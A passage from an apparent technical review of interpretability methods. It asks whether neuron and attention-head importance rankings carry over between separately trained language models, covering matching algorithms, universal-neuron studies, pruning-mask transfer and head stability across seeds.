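| Position in the layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
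| Importance score in A | 9 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Importance score in B | 1 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Rank in A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Rank in B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Pairing the heads by position gives rank differences of 3, 1, 1 and 1, so Σd² is 12 and the Spearman correlation is 1 − (6 × 12)/(4 × 15) = −0.2. The correlation is 1 when each head is paired with its own copy, because every head has the same rank in both models. The models are identical, so the negative correlation comes entirely from pairing the heads by position.

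The correlation by position averages zero over all 24 possible orders. Across a whole model, however, pairing heads by index can give a positive correlation. If heads matter more in some layers than in others, and those layers are the same in both models, the two rankings will partly agree even if the order within each layer is random. This agreement comes from differences between layers, so it doesn't help in choosing between heads in the same layer.

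### Best match by activation

The simplest way to find a neuron's counterpart is to run both models on the same text and look for the neuron whose activations rise and fall with it. Gurnee and colleagues compute the correlation between neuron i of one model and neuron j of the other,

ρ(i, j) = E[(v_i − μ_i)(v_j − μ_j)] / (σ_i σ_j)

where v is a neuron's activation on a token, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation. The counterpart of i is the j with the highest correlation. They used 100 million tokens and searched every layer of the second model. In their 2015 work on image classifiers, Li and colleagues searched only the same layer. They also tried mutual information, which can detect relationships that correlation misses, and seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

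A high correlation shows that two neurons respond to the same inputs, but they may still write different things into the residual stream. Correlation also doesn't account for scale, so a neuron can correlate perfectly with one whose activations are ten times larger, even though removing it might do much less damage. The method also needs activations from both models at corresponding points in the text, which is a problem if the models split text into different tokens.

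### Best match by attention pattern

For attention heads, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compare where the heads attend. On each prompt, a head produces a matrix of attention weights with one row and one column per token. They flatten this matrix into a vector and take the cosine similarity between the vectors of two heads:

s(i, j) = average over prompts p of cos(A_i(p), A_j(p))

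The counterpart of head i is whichever head in the same layer of the other model has the highest s. Head i's stability score is the average of this highest value over all the other training runs. The rows and columns of the attention matrices stand for the same tokens in both models, so the comparison doesn't require aligning the models' internal coordinates.

Two heads with the same pattern can still copy different information from the tokens they attend to. The scores also depend on prompt length. In a GPT-style model, the first token can attend only to itself, so every head has the same first row. That row adds 1 to the dot product of any two matrices, and each matrix has a norm of at most √n for a prompt of n tokens. Their cosine similarity is therefore at least 1/n, which is 0.2 for a 5-token prompt and 0.02 for a 50-token prompt. Bali and colleagues tested prompts across this range,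 so this minimum could explain part of any difference in scores between short and long prompts.

Bali and colleagues note that their rule doesn't depend on the order of the heads and so needs no one-to-one matching. But the rule lets several heads share a counterpart. If model A has three heads that attend to the previous token and model B has one, all three will match it closely, and A will look fully matched. A researcher who then used A's top heads to make a shortlist for B could end up listing the same head three times.

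The direction of the search matters too. A search that starts from B finds a good match in A for B's one previous-token head, but leaves out two of A's three such heads. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) gives an example in which two networks of three neurons each have a best-match similarity of 0 to each other, but both have a similarity of 1 to a third network with six neurons. A wide layer will tend to look similar to other layers because it offers so many candidates.

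### The best of many candidates

One candidate will always score highest, even if none is a true counterpart. If correlations between unrelated neurons are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 12 independent candidates will have a correlation of about 0.08 on average. With 98,304 independent candidates, the number of neurons in GPT-2 medium, the average rises to about 0.22. Bali and colleagues found that scores rose slightly when they let heads match across layers, and they attribute the increase to the larger pool of candidates.

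More data doesn't solve this problem. With 100 million tokens, the sampling error of a correlation is tiny, so the spread in correlations between unrelated neurons mostly reflects real but incidental similarity. For example, two neurons may both be more active on rare words and have nothing else in common.

Gurnee and colleagues estimate how much of a match to expect anyway by scrambling the second model's neurons. They multiply the activations of each layer by a random matrix, which acts approximately as a rotation. Each neuron gives way to a random mixture of all the neurons in its layer, so the number of candidates stays the same and the layer as a whole carries roughly the same information. They then find the best match among the mixtures and subtract it:

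excess correlation of i = average over models of (best ρ with real neurons − best ρ with mixtures)

This corrects for the size of the pool and the general similarity of the layers, leaving how closely individual neurons line up. Even with the baseline, several neurons can share a counterpart.

Subtracting the correlation that remains after a random rotation can remove most of an apparent match. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) matched individual hidden-state coordinates between Pythia-160M and other language models. It chose each match on one set of sentences and measured it on another, so that chance matches would not inflate the result. The average correlation was 0.27, compared with 0.25 after a random rotation. It was higher without rotation in all 12 pairs of models, so the coordinates are shared to some degree,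 but random axes did nearly as well. Two seeds of Pythia-160M reached 0.30, and rotation lowered their correlation by about as much as it did for models from different families. This suggests that most of the extra similarity between seeds lies in the hidden states as a whole rather than in individual coordinates.

Rotation doesn't suit attention heads, because they aren't coordinates. A possible substitute is to compare each head with the others in its layer. Bali and colleagues calculated the average of these similarities, but the highest would be a fairer baseline, because a head's match in another model is also the most similar head found there. If a head has a similarity of 0.65 to another head in its layer, a match of 0.70 in another model is weak evidence that it has a counterpart there.

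### One-to-one assignment

To stop components from sharing a counterpart, researchers can require a one-to-one matching. They look for the permutation π that maximises the total similarity,

Σᵢ s(i, π(i))

Matching the components of two layers one-to-one is a standard assignment problem, so it doesn't require trying every permutation, which would be infeasible for a large layer. The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best matching in time that grows only polynomially with the number of components. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) uses this approach to match the units of two networks by their activations.

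The best total can give a component something other than its own best match. Take two heads in A and two in B, with these invented similarities:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The best-match rule matches both A1 and A2 to B1. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because this totals 1.65 and the alternative totals only 1.00. A1's match is slightly worse than under the best-match rule, but A2 keeps a reasonable one.

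One-to-one matching sometimes leaves a component without a reasonable partner. Li and colleagues give the example of one network that uses six filters to represent faces and another that uses five. The algorithm can match five of the six, but it has to pair the sixth with something almost unrelated. In their image classifiers, the two methods agreed for most of the well-matched units, and where they disagreed the one-to-one match was often much worse. A researcher should therefore treat pairs below a minimum similarity as unmatched, so that the ranks of unrelated components don't enter the comparison.

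Matching layers of different sizes takes an extra step. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) describes adding dummy neurons to the smaller layer, with a very high matching penalty, so that the surplus neurons in the larger layer have no real counterpart. Khosla and Williams instead allow partial matches. If one layer has N neurons and the other has M, each neuron in the first distributes a total weight of 1/N across the second layer, where each neuron receives a total of 1/M. This treats both layers symmetrically, but a neuron can be partly matched to several counterparts, so anyone comparing importance scores has to decide how to combine the counterparts' scores.

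With more than two models, matching A to B and B to C may give a head a different counterpart in C than matching A to C directly. *Model Merging* (2026) points out that most permutation methods work on pairs and depend on which model is the reference. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) avoids choosing a reference model by matching every seed to an average network, recomputing the average and matching again. For the ten seeds of one PolyPythias model size, a shared reference like this would replace 45 pairwise matchings that might contradict one another.

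### Matching by weights

Researchers can also match components without running the models, by comparing weights. For a transformer this takes some care, because heads that do exactly the same thing can have very different weights. A head's attention scores depend on its query matrix W_Q and key matrix W_K only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix M, and W_K by the transpose of M⁻¹, changes both matrices but not the product:

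(W_Q M)(W_K M⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q M M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

The same is true of the value and output matrices, whose product determines what the head writes. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, therefore compare the products. With QK for the first and OV for the second, the cost of pairing head i with head j is

C(i, j) = ‖QK_i − QK_j‖² + ‖OV_i − OV_j‖²

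and the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the lowest total cost. This covers what a head writes as well as where it attends, which attention patterns alone don't. But the two models must first have the same coordinates in their residual streams. Someone can rotate the whole stream of a transformer and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaving the outputs unchanged, so Theus and colleagues estimate a rotation between the models before they compare any heads.

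### Orthogonal alignment

Estimating that rotation is an orthogonal Procrustes problem. Let X and Y hold the activations of two layers of equal width, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. The problem is to find the matrix Q that minimises

‖X − YQ‖, subject to QᵀQ = I

The condition allows rotations and reflections but not stretching. If the singular value decomposition of YᵀX is UΣVᵀ, then the solution is Q = UVᵀ. Theus and colleagues do the same with weights instead of activations.

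Permutations are a special case of orthogonal matrices, so the best-fitting orthogonal matrix Q always fits at least as well as the best one-to-one matching of the same activations. But Q usually pairs each neuron in one layer with a mixture of all the neurons in the other. A perfect fit would therefore be evidence for representational universality, but it would not identify a single neuron or head as the counterpart of another.

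More flexible maps are riskier still. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) warns that a deep network used as the map can match unrelated models, in which case the fit measures the map's capacity. Testing the map on new data helps. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) compares permutation, rigid and linear maps on models that include Pythia-160M, but it measures the errors on the models' training data. If the maps are also fitted to this data, a more flexible map will tend to look better whether or not its extra flexibility captures a real similarity between the models.

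### Combinations and missing counterparts

Li and colleagues found that 17% of the units in the first layer of one image classifier had no match in another with a correlation above 0.5. The share was 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth.

Some of these units corresponded to small groups of units in the other network. Li and colleagues trained a linear map to predict each unit of one network from the units of the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. On average, the map used 4.7 units to predict each unit in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. In the deeper layers, predictions were poor even without the penalty, and they couldn't tell whether the features were unique to one network or the map had trained badly.

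A transformer head can divide in a simpler way. Theus and colleagues point out that a head is equivalent to two heads with the same attention pattern, one writing a share α of the original output and the other writing 1 − α. Suppose that model A from the reordering example also has an idle fifth head, and that someone replaces it with a copy of the top head and halves the output of both. The network still computes the same function, but the ranking changes. Michel and colleagues' gate score multiplies a head's output by the gradient, so if the scores of 9, 5, 2 and 1 are gate scores, each half now scores 4.5 and the head that scored 5 moves to the top. A one-to-one matching would find only one of the halves, so the most important head in A would seem less important in B.

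### Checking a matching

One way to test a matching procedure is to shuffle a network's units and see whether the procedure can undo the shuffle. In *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* (2026), matching by weights correctly matched every unit in three networks, including two standard image classifiers. This is the easiest case, since every unit has an exact copy. The test can expose a bad procedure, but passing it doesn't show that a procedure will work on separately trained models.

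Researchers often test a match between two models' components by averaging the models' weights after matching. If the paired components do the same job, the averaged network should still work. The usual measure is the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises above the two models' own losses on a straight line between their weights. Theus and colleagues trained two small GPT-2-style models and found a barrier of 4.35 without matching, 4.04 after matching by activations and 1.57 after matching by weights. When they then adjusted the alignment by gradient descent to lower the loss along the line, the barrier fell to 0.41.

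Matching by weights did much worse on the Pythia models that Li and Shen tested. It lowered the barrier only from 6.28 to 6.04 at 160 million parameters, and raised the barrier from 4.99 to 5.65 at 410 million. When Li and Shen kept the same pairings of heads and neurons and adjusted only the rotations and other continuous symmetries, the barrier at 160 million parameters fell to 0.18. Theus and colleagues likewise found that further training left the pairings essentially unchanged and improved the rotation of the residual stream. Most of the barrier therefore came from misaligned coordinates rather than wrong pairings. A low barrier still doesn't confirm each pair, because a wrong pairing would do little harm if the model hardly uses the component.

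### Reusing a pruning mask

Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, directly tested whether matching makes a ranking from one network useful in another. They ranked individual weights by size to produce a pruning mask, which specifies the weights to keep. They started from Frankle and Carbin's (2019) lottery ticket hypothesis that a large network contains a much smaller one that can reach about the same accuracy when trained alone from its original initial weights. The same mask works less well with other initial weights, and Adnan and colleagues suspected that this was because the new network would order its units differently.

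In one experiment, researchers trained two dense (unpruned) image classifiers, A and B, from different random weights. They pruned A in rounds, each time removing the smallest 20% of the remaining weights and training again. Then they used the Hungarian algorithm to match the units of A to those of B by their activations, one layer at a time, and reordered A's mask (the record of which weights were kept) to match B's units. They returned B to its weights from an early point in training, applied the reordered mask and trained the remaining weights. For comparison, they repeated this last step with the mask in its original order, and they also trained A with its own mask.

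The networks were ResNet20 and VGG11, trained on the small image sets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ResNet50, trained on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images. The masks removed 80–97% of the weights for ResNet20, up to 90% for VGG11 and up to 95% for ResNet50. In the table, "width" is the number of channels in each layer as a multiple of the standard ResNet20. Training restarted from epoch 50 of 200 for the CIFAR networks and from epoch 25 of 80 for the ImageNet network.

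| Network and data | Weights removed | A with its own mask | B with A's mask, original order | B with A's mask, reordered | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, width 1, CIFAR-10 | 97% | 89.0% | 85.3% | 86.4% | 30% |
| ResNet20, width 16, CIFAR-10 | 97% | 96.1% | 95.1% | 95.9% | 78% |
| ResNet20, width 1, CIFAR-100 | 97% | 56.9% | 49.2% | 52.6% | 45% |
| ResNet20, width 16, CIFAR-100 | 97% | 81.1% | 76.9% | 79.6% | 64% |
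| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 91.1% | 89.8% | 91.0% | 95% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 95% | 68.1% | 60.8% | 62.8% | 27% |

Reordering helped in every row. Unlike a random mask, the mask in its original order still keeps the right proportion of weights in each layer. The improvement from reordering therefore comes from the ranking within layers, which permutation symmetry hides.

Reordering helped little under easier conditions. With 80% of the weights removed from the narrowest ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy only from 90.7% to 90.8%. It also helped little when B started from its original random weights. On CIFAR-100, with 97% of the weights removed at width 1, accuracy rose from 49.7% to 50.3%, and even A with its own mask reached only 51.1%. Most of the improvement appeared only after B had trained as a dense network for several epochs.

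Adnan and colleagues found that wider networks were easier to match. As width increased, the loss barrier between the matched networks shrank, and the reordered mask generally recovered more of the lost accuracy. Width also mattered in earlier work on averaging networks, where the first successful demonstration needed networks 16 to 32 times wider than normal, according to *BUMP* (2026). The weak ImageNet result fits this pattern, since the ResNet50 had its standard width. Adnan and colleagues also suggest that the matching was worse because they used only a small part of the training data for it.

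These results show that a ranking from one image classifier can contain useful information about another, and that comparing by index loses some of that information. The rankings were of weights by size, in networks with the same architecture, so the results don't establish that rankings of heads or neurons by ablation would transfer between language models.

The method's main drawback is that finding the permutation requires training B as a dense network, so the method doesn't help if the aim is to avoid that training. Matching can start before B is fully trained. On CIFAR-10 at width 1, with 90% of the weights removed, a permutation found after 5 epochs of B's training gave 89.2% accuracy, compared with 89.5% after all 200 epochs and 88.8% without reordering. With 95% removed, early matching gave 87.4%, hardly better than the 87.3% without reordering, while matching after full training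 gave 88.3%. Interpretability researchers who compare two finished models don't have this problem, because both networks are already trained.

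## Neurons that recur across seeds and whether they are the important ones

In small GPT-2 models, only a few percent of neurons have a convincing counterpart in another training run. A neuron ranking could still transfer if those few percent included the neurons that matter most. But researchers have mostly tested whether neurons with counterparts are important, rather than whether the most important neurons have counterparts.

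### How many neurons recur

Gurnee and colleagues ran the founding study on the Stanford GPT-2 models, comparing one seed of each size with the other four. They called a neuron universal if its correlation with its best match in each of those four seeds exceeded the rotated baseline by more than 0.5 on average. They also ran the test on Pythia-160M.

| Model | Neurons | Share that recur | Approximate number |
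|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | 4.16% | 1,530 |
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1.23% | 1,250 |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% | 460 |

GPT-2 medium has exactly 1,253 universal neurons, or 1.27%, slightly above the published percentage. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universality may fall as models grow, but size can't fully explain the differences, because Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT-2 small, yet its percentage of universal neurons is less than a third as high.

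A neuron that recurred in one of the other models usually recurred in all of them. For the average neuron, the best match was only 0.049 higher in the model where it was highest than in the model where it was lowest. For universal neurons, the gap was 0.105. The best match also tended to be at a similar depth. Gurnee and colleagues therefore suggest searching only adjacent layers in larger models, where comparing every pair of neurons would take too much computation.

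In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) used 5 million tokens to follow the five GPT-2 small models through training. The share of universal neurons was 4.74% a quarter of the way through, 5.56% at the halfway point and 5.71% at three quarters. These figures may be higher than 4.16% partly because Nandan and colleagues compared the reference model with one other model at a time instead of averaging over four. The share also depends heavily on the threshold, for which there is no principled value. At three quarters of training, a threshold of 0.4 gave 11.33% and 0.6 gave 2.41%.

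More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The figure was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in the early-middle layers.

### What the recurring neurons do

Gurnee and colleagues sorted many of the universal neurons into families. The largest family is unigram neurons, which activate on a specific word or piece of a word and are mostly in the first two layers. Some respond to a single letter and to words that begin with it, and 18 of the 26 letters have such a universal neuron. Other neurons respond to the previous token, to position in the text, to grammatical features such as negation and plurals, or to topics such as places in Canada.

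In later layers, nearly all the universal neurons raise or lower the probability of a related group of next tokens, such as years. Neurons that raise a group's probability become more common after the middle of the network, but neurons that lower it outnumber them near the end. This pattern was very similar in all five GPT-2 medium models and in Pythia models from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The depth at which a kind of neuron appears can therefore be similar across models even if most individual neurons have no counterpart.

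The study's evidence that universal neurons are important is indirect. These neurons usually have larger weights than others in their layer. Training with weight decay penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them presumably lowers the loss by enough to offset the penalty. But weight size alone is a poor guide to importance. Gurnee and colleagues found that most of the neurons with the largest weights in GPT-2 medium respond only to the marker at the beginning of the text.

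One exception was a neuron in the last layer that had almost no direct effect on which token the model favoured. Artificially raising its activation made the model less confident but left the rank of the correct token mostly unchanged. This shows what the neuron can do, but not how much the model normally depends on it.

Ablating neurons one at a time could also miss the importance of some universal neurons, because many have near-duplicates in the same model. For example, Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 neurons that respond to the beginning of the text. Like redundant heads, such neurons could all rank low. But few of the near-duplicates had nearly identical weights, and some may respond differently to rarer inputs.

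### Removing the recurring neurons

The most direct evidence that recurring neurons matter comes from *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), in which Bau, Belinkov and colleagues studied translation models built from LSTMs, an earlier type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. They trained three models per target language on different parts of the data, and ranked the 500 neurons in one layer of each by their highest correlation with any neuron in another model. In an English–Spanish model, zeroing the top 50 neurons lowered the BLEU score, a measure of translation quality out of 100, by 15–20 points, compared with 2–3 points for the bottom 50.

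*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) found an even larger contrast in models with about 2,000 neurons. Removing the 50 most shared neurons lowered BLEU by 15–20 points, while removing the 50 least shared lowered it by 0.5. An LSTM language model showed the same trend.

Both studies compared groups of equal size, so the number of neurons removed can't explain the difference. But the least shared neurons may be unusually dispensable, so a random group would have better shown how the most shared neurons compare with typical ones. Dalvi and colleagues also tried two rankings that need only one model, by variance and by distance from the mean. Fewer than 5 of the top 50 neurons on these lists were also among the 50 most shared, and removing neurons in these orders did less damage than removing the most shared first.

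Nandan and colleagues applied the test to a transformer, GPT-2 small. Zeroing the universal neurons caused a substantial rise in loss and a substantial change in the model's predictions. They also zeroed the neurons below the threshold and report that "ablating all non-universal neurons produces minimal change".

The paper doesn't report the size of this control group. If it contained all the non-universal neurons, it had about 34,800 neurons at three quarters of training, compared with about 2,100 in the universal group. Each neuron has 768 input weights and 768 output weights, so the control would have disabled about 53 million of the model's 124 million parameters. That would mean GPT-2 small kept working almost normally without 94% of its MLP neurons.

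Neurons outside the most shared or highest-ranked group probably matter too. In Bau and colleagues' translation models, removing only the least shared 10% of neurons in one layer did measurable damage. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) tested several language models on grammar and replaced the 1% of units most relevant to each task with their mean activation. Performance fell by 7.88% on average, but doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82%, so most of the drop did not depend on which units were selected.

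Zero ablation doesn't explain the result either. In the same grammar study, the damage from zero ablation and from mean ablation correlated at 0.988 or above in five of the seven models, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2, where mean activations are often far from zero. Zeroing can therefore do extra damage in GPT-2. This should affect universal neurons less than others, since Gurnee and colleagues found that they are inactive most of the time, when their output is already near zero. The extra damage should have fallen mainly on the control group, which makes that group's minimal change even more surprising.

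The explanation may be that the control was in fact a smaller sample of the non-universal neurons, or that the ablation code has a fault. A control with the same number of neurons in each layer as the universal group would remove the doubt about size.

Much of the effect may also come from one layer. When Nandan and colleagues ablated the universal neurons one layer at a time, ablating those in the first layer did far more damage than ablating those in any deeper layer. They show this in charts without giving values, and they don't report the total effect with the first layer left out, so the first layer's share is unknown. A large effect there would make sense because the first layer contains many of the unigram neurons, which add information about the current token that every later layer can use. Ablating non-universal neurons in the first layer did little damage, so being in that layer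 doesn't explain the effect by itself. But the universal neurons in the other eleven layers could still be only modestly important.

### Important neurons need not recur

Most recurring neurons could be important without most important neurons recurring, and the reverse is also possible. In a hypothetical model with 40,000 neurons, suppose 2,000 recur in another training run and a researcher counts the top 10% by ablation score, or 4,000 neurons, as important. Even if all 2,000 recurring neurons were important, half of the important neurons would not recur.

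| | Important | Not important | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Does not recur | 3,000 | 35,000 | 38,000 |
| Total | 4,000 | 36,000 | 40,000 |

Half of the recurring neurons are important, compared with about 8% of the others. An ablation study with groups of equal size would show a large difference, and a researcher could correctly conclude from it that recurring neurons tend to be important. Yet 3,000 of the 4,000 important neurons have no counterpart in the other model, so the researcher could not find three quarters of this model's shortlist there.

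Bayes' rule connects the two proportions:

P(recurs | important) = P(important | recurs) × P(recurs) / P(important)

With the figures above, this is 0.5 × 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.25. Because so few neurons recur, they can make up a small share of the important neurons even when a high proportion of recurring neurons are important.

The published counts limit how much of a long list of important neurons could transfer across seeds. In GPT-2 medium, the top 5% is 4,915 neurons, but only 1,253 neurons recur at the 0.5 threshold. Even if every recurring neuron were on the list, at most about a quarter of the list could have counterparts. The top 1% is 983 neurons, all of which could recur, so the counts don't settle whether a list that short would transfer.

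A neuron ranking can transfer only if important neurons tend to recur and their counterparts are also important in the second model. Both 2018 studies started from the hypothesis that important neurons would appear in several models. To test it, they selected neurons that did and showed that these were important. This supports the claim that recurring neurons tend to be important, but it provides little evidence about how many important neurons the selection missed.

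If GPT-2 small really worked almost as well without any of its non-universal neurons in Nandan and colleagues' control, few of those neurons could be essential, and nearly all the important ones would recur. Of the study's results, this one would most help the case for transfer, but it is also the least plausible. If the control removed only a small sample of those neurons, the experiment supports only the same claim as the 2018 studies.

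A neuron with a useful function can lack a clear counterpart in other models. Bau and colleagues looked in each model for the neuron that best detected whether a word was inside parentheses. In three English–Arabic models, this neuron ranked 4th, 17th and 119th out of 500 by its correlation with neurons in other models. The neuron ranked 119th was a poorer detector, with an F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.38, and the second-best neuron in that model scored 0.36. In the other two models, the best neuron scored about 0.6, well ahead of the second. One training run may have concentrated most of the parenthesis detection in a single neuron while another divided it between neurons, but Bau and colleagues didn't measure the effect of removing them.

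### Larger models

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, extended the search to models from unrelated families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5) with up to about 30 billion parameters. They paired models of similar size and counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's most correlated neuron in the paired model. They set no minimum correlation, so their counts aren't comparable with Gurnee and colleagues'. When they shuffled the inputs of one model, only 20–100 matches remained, so chance explains few of the matches found without shuffling.

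The number of matched neurons grew as a power of the total number, with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7. The smallest models had 40,000 neurons and the largest had 2 million, about 50 times as many. With an exponent of 0.6, the largest models would have about 10 times as many matched neurons as the smallest, but the matched share would be only a fifth as large. This lowers the maximum that could transfer when someone inspects a fixed percentage of neurons, but not when they inspect a fixed number, such as the top 100.

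Dravid and colleagues explain the trend with a theory in which important things do recur. They suppose that a model has more features to represent than neurons, and that the r-th most important feature has importance w_r proportional to r^(−β), with β greater than 1. Each feature has an isolation score s_r, the ratio of the feature's own signal to everything else in the neuron that represents it best. With N neurons and a constant κ, the model divides a limited amount of isolation among its features so as to

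maximise Σ w_r log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN

The logarithm means that making a clean feature even cleaner brings diminishing returns. The solution is

s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for r below a cutoff r₀, and 0 beyond it

The cutoff grows as N^(1/β), and so does the number of features isolated well enough to recur. The observed exponents imply a β between about 1.4 and 2. If a feature has isolation s in each of two models, the expected correlation between its neurons is s/(1 + s). This correlation is 0.5 when the feature accounts for half of each neuron's variance.

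Under this theory, the most important features get the cleanest neurons and are the most likely to recur. If β is 5/3, the top 1,000 features would account for about 99% of total importance. Dravid and colleagues assume this distribution rather than measuring it, and they assume that both models share it. They also define importance for features, whereas an ablation ranking scores neurons. Removing a neuron that mixes 50 minor features could hurt performance substantially even if the neuron has no counterpart in another training run, because that run would mix the features differently.

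The experiments tested how selective the recurring neurons are, but didn't ablate any. One recurring neuron in Pythia-6.9B identified JavaScript among code in six languages with an F1 score of 0.98, while a non-recurring neuron that also responds to JavaScript scored 0.09. A neuron this selective would be useful to an interpretability researcher, but removing it might barely affect the model's performance.

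### Changes within one training run

Neurons can stop being important even within a single training run, where they can be identified by index and don't need to be matched. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) followed the neurons that carry each of 169 Python constructs in OpenCoder-1.5B over 2 trillion tokens of training. For the 16 constructs where grammar fixes the next token, the model's loss on that token reached its lowest level within the first 4% of training, but the model kept growing more dependent on the neurons carrying those constructs. At 84 billion tokens, removing the neurons that carried them at that point raised the loss by 0.25 nats more than removing a random set. At the end of training, the difference for the set carrying them then was 0.40 nats.

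But the sets kept changing. When Wilam removed the neurons identified at 84 billion tokens from the finished model, the damage was indistinguishable from the damage caused by removing a random set. No set re-formed after it changed, though the changes weren't completely random, since neurons that left a set were three times as likely to return as comparable neurons were to join.

This is compatible with the persistence above 80% that Nandan and colleagues report. They tracked only the roughly 5% of neurons that recur across seeds, and checked whether these still had a match, not whether the model still depended on them for the same thing. Wilam tracked the neurons that mattered for particular constructs, whether or not they recur across seeds. If the important neurons for a construct change this much within one run, there is little reason to expect a second run to produce matching ones. But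 the learning rate was constant, and the important neurons might change less if it fell towards the end, as it does in many training runs.

### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured what share of a language model's most important neurons recur in another seed, or to have compared the ablation scores of matched neurons. The closest test is by Adnan and colleagues, who ranked weights by size and transferred the resulting pruning masks between image classifiers. Results for neurons also can't be assumed to apply to attention heads, where the trend seems to be the opposite.

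The public GPT-2 and Pythia seeds are enough to test directly whether important neurons recur. A researcher could score every neuron in two seeds by attribution, confirm the top few hundred in each by ablation, and count how many of the first model's top neurons have a counterpart in the second above the threshold. Random neurons from the same layers would serve as the baseline. For matched pairs, the researcher could correlate the two importance scores and compare that correlation with the noise ceiling from a second sample of text. The researcher would also need to ablate near-duplicates both individually and together.

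## Attention heads that recur across seeds and whether they are the important ones

Neurons that recur across training runs seem to matter more than those that don't, but the main study of attention heads found weak evidence of the opposite. Bali and colleagues matched each head to the one with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another model. In later layers, ablating heads with poorer matches tended to do more damage. If that holds, the most important heads may be the hardest to find again in a retrained model.

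### Stability by depth

Bali and colleagues trained 1,210 GPT-style models in 26 configurations. Twenty-four of the configurations cover every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, MLP blocks or none, and two optimisers. They trained 50 seeds of each, on 2 billion tokens of text per model. The other two configurations are GPT-2 small with each optimiser. They trained five seeds of each, on 9 billion tokens per model.

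For each configuration, the researchers chose one model as the anchor and matched its heads to those of every other seed, using 100 short prompts written by ChatGPT. Each head's stability score is the average of its best matches across up to 49 retrained models, but the scores describe only the anchor's heads.

In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in layer 1, fell to about 0.70 in layer 5, and rose again in later layers. Across the 8- and 12-layer configurations, the least stable layer was 40–80% of the way through the network. Deeper models also had a wider gap between their most and least stable layers. The pattern held when heads could be matched across layers. Most heads still matched one at the same depth, though middle-layer heads matched heads in neighbouring layers more often than other heads did.

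The dip may partly reflect how similar the heads within a layer are to one another. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the middle layers were the most distinctive, while those in early and late layers were more alike. A match of 0.70 where heads are distinctive could therefore be better evidence that a head has a specific counterpart in another seed than a match of 0.95 where heads are similar.

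Stability also fell sharply as the prompts grew from 5 to 50 words, partly because very short prompts inflate the similarity of any two attention patterns. Even so, scores from prompts of 50 words or fewer may overstate how similarly two models' heads behave on a document of several thousand words.

### Weight decay

Training choices that don't change a model's performance can still affect how well its heads match those of another run. Bali and colleagues noticed that layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation between weight size and stability was negative in all 18 configurations with at least four layers, but it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96, and each value was calculated from only 4 to 12 layers. They suspected that unchecked weight growth was making the runs diverge.

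To test this, they trained every architecture with both Adam without weight decay and AdamW with it. With AdamW, stability rose clearly in all the models without MLP blocks and in the 8- and 12-layer models with them, but only a little in the shallow models with MLP blocks. The gap between the most and least stable layers narrowed, and the least stable layer stayed at about the same depth. Perplexity was nearly the same with either optimiser.

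For GPT-2 small, the AdamW runs also used twice the learning rate of the Adam runs, so weight decay may not be the whole explanation there. The smaller models were trained with the same learning rate under both optimisers, so they give the cleaner comparison.

Developers commonly train large language models with weight decay, so the lower Adam scores probably understate how well heads in those models would match. Bali and colleagues didn't test whether weight decay also makes importance rankings more alike.

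### Agreement above the level of single heads

Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream varied less between seeds than the heads that write to it, in every type of model. They compared streams with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether prompts with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in another. Rotating a model's residual stream doesn't affect CKA, so the two models' streams don't need to be aligned first. The study compared heads by the similarity of their attention patterns, which is a different scale, so the size of the gap between stream and head scores has no clear meaning.

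Attention also looks more consistent when researchers measure it across the whole model instead of head by head. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) measured how much total attention each token of a document receives, after removing the effect of position. It compared each of 50 Pythia runs with the average of the other nine at its size. Agreement was 0.78 at 14 million parameters, 0.95 at 160 million and 0.94 at 410 million. Two single runs would agree less, because averaging nine runs smooths out their individual peculiarities.

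Two models can therefore attend to much the same tokens but divide that attention differently among their heads, and a ranking of heads depends on that division.

### Less stable heads and ablation damage

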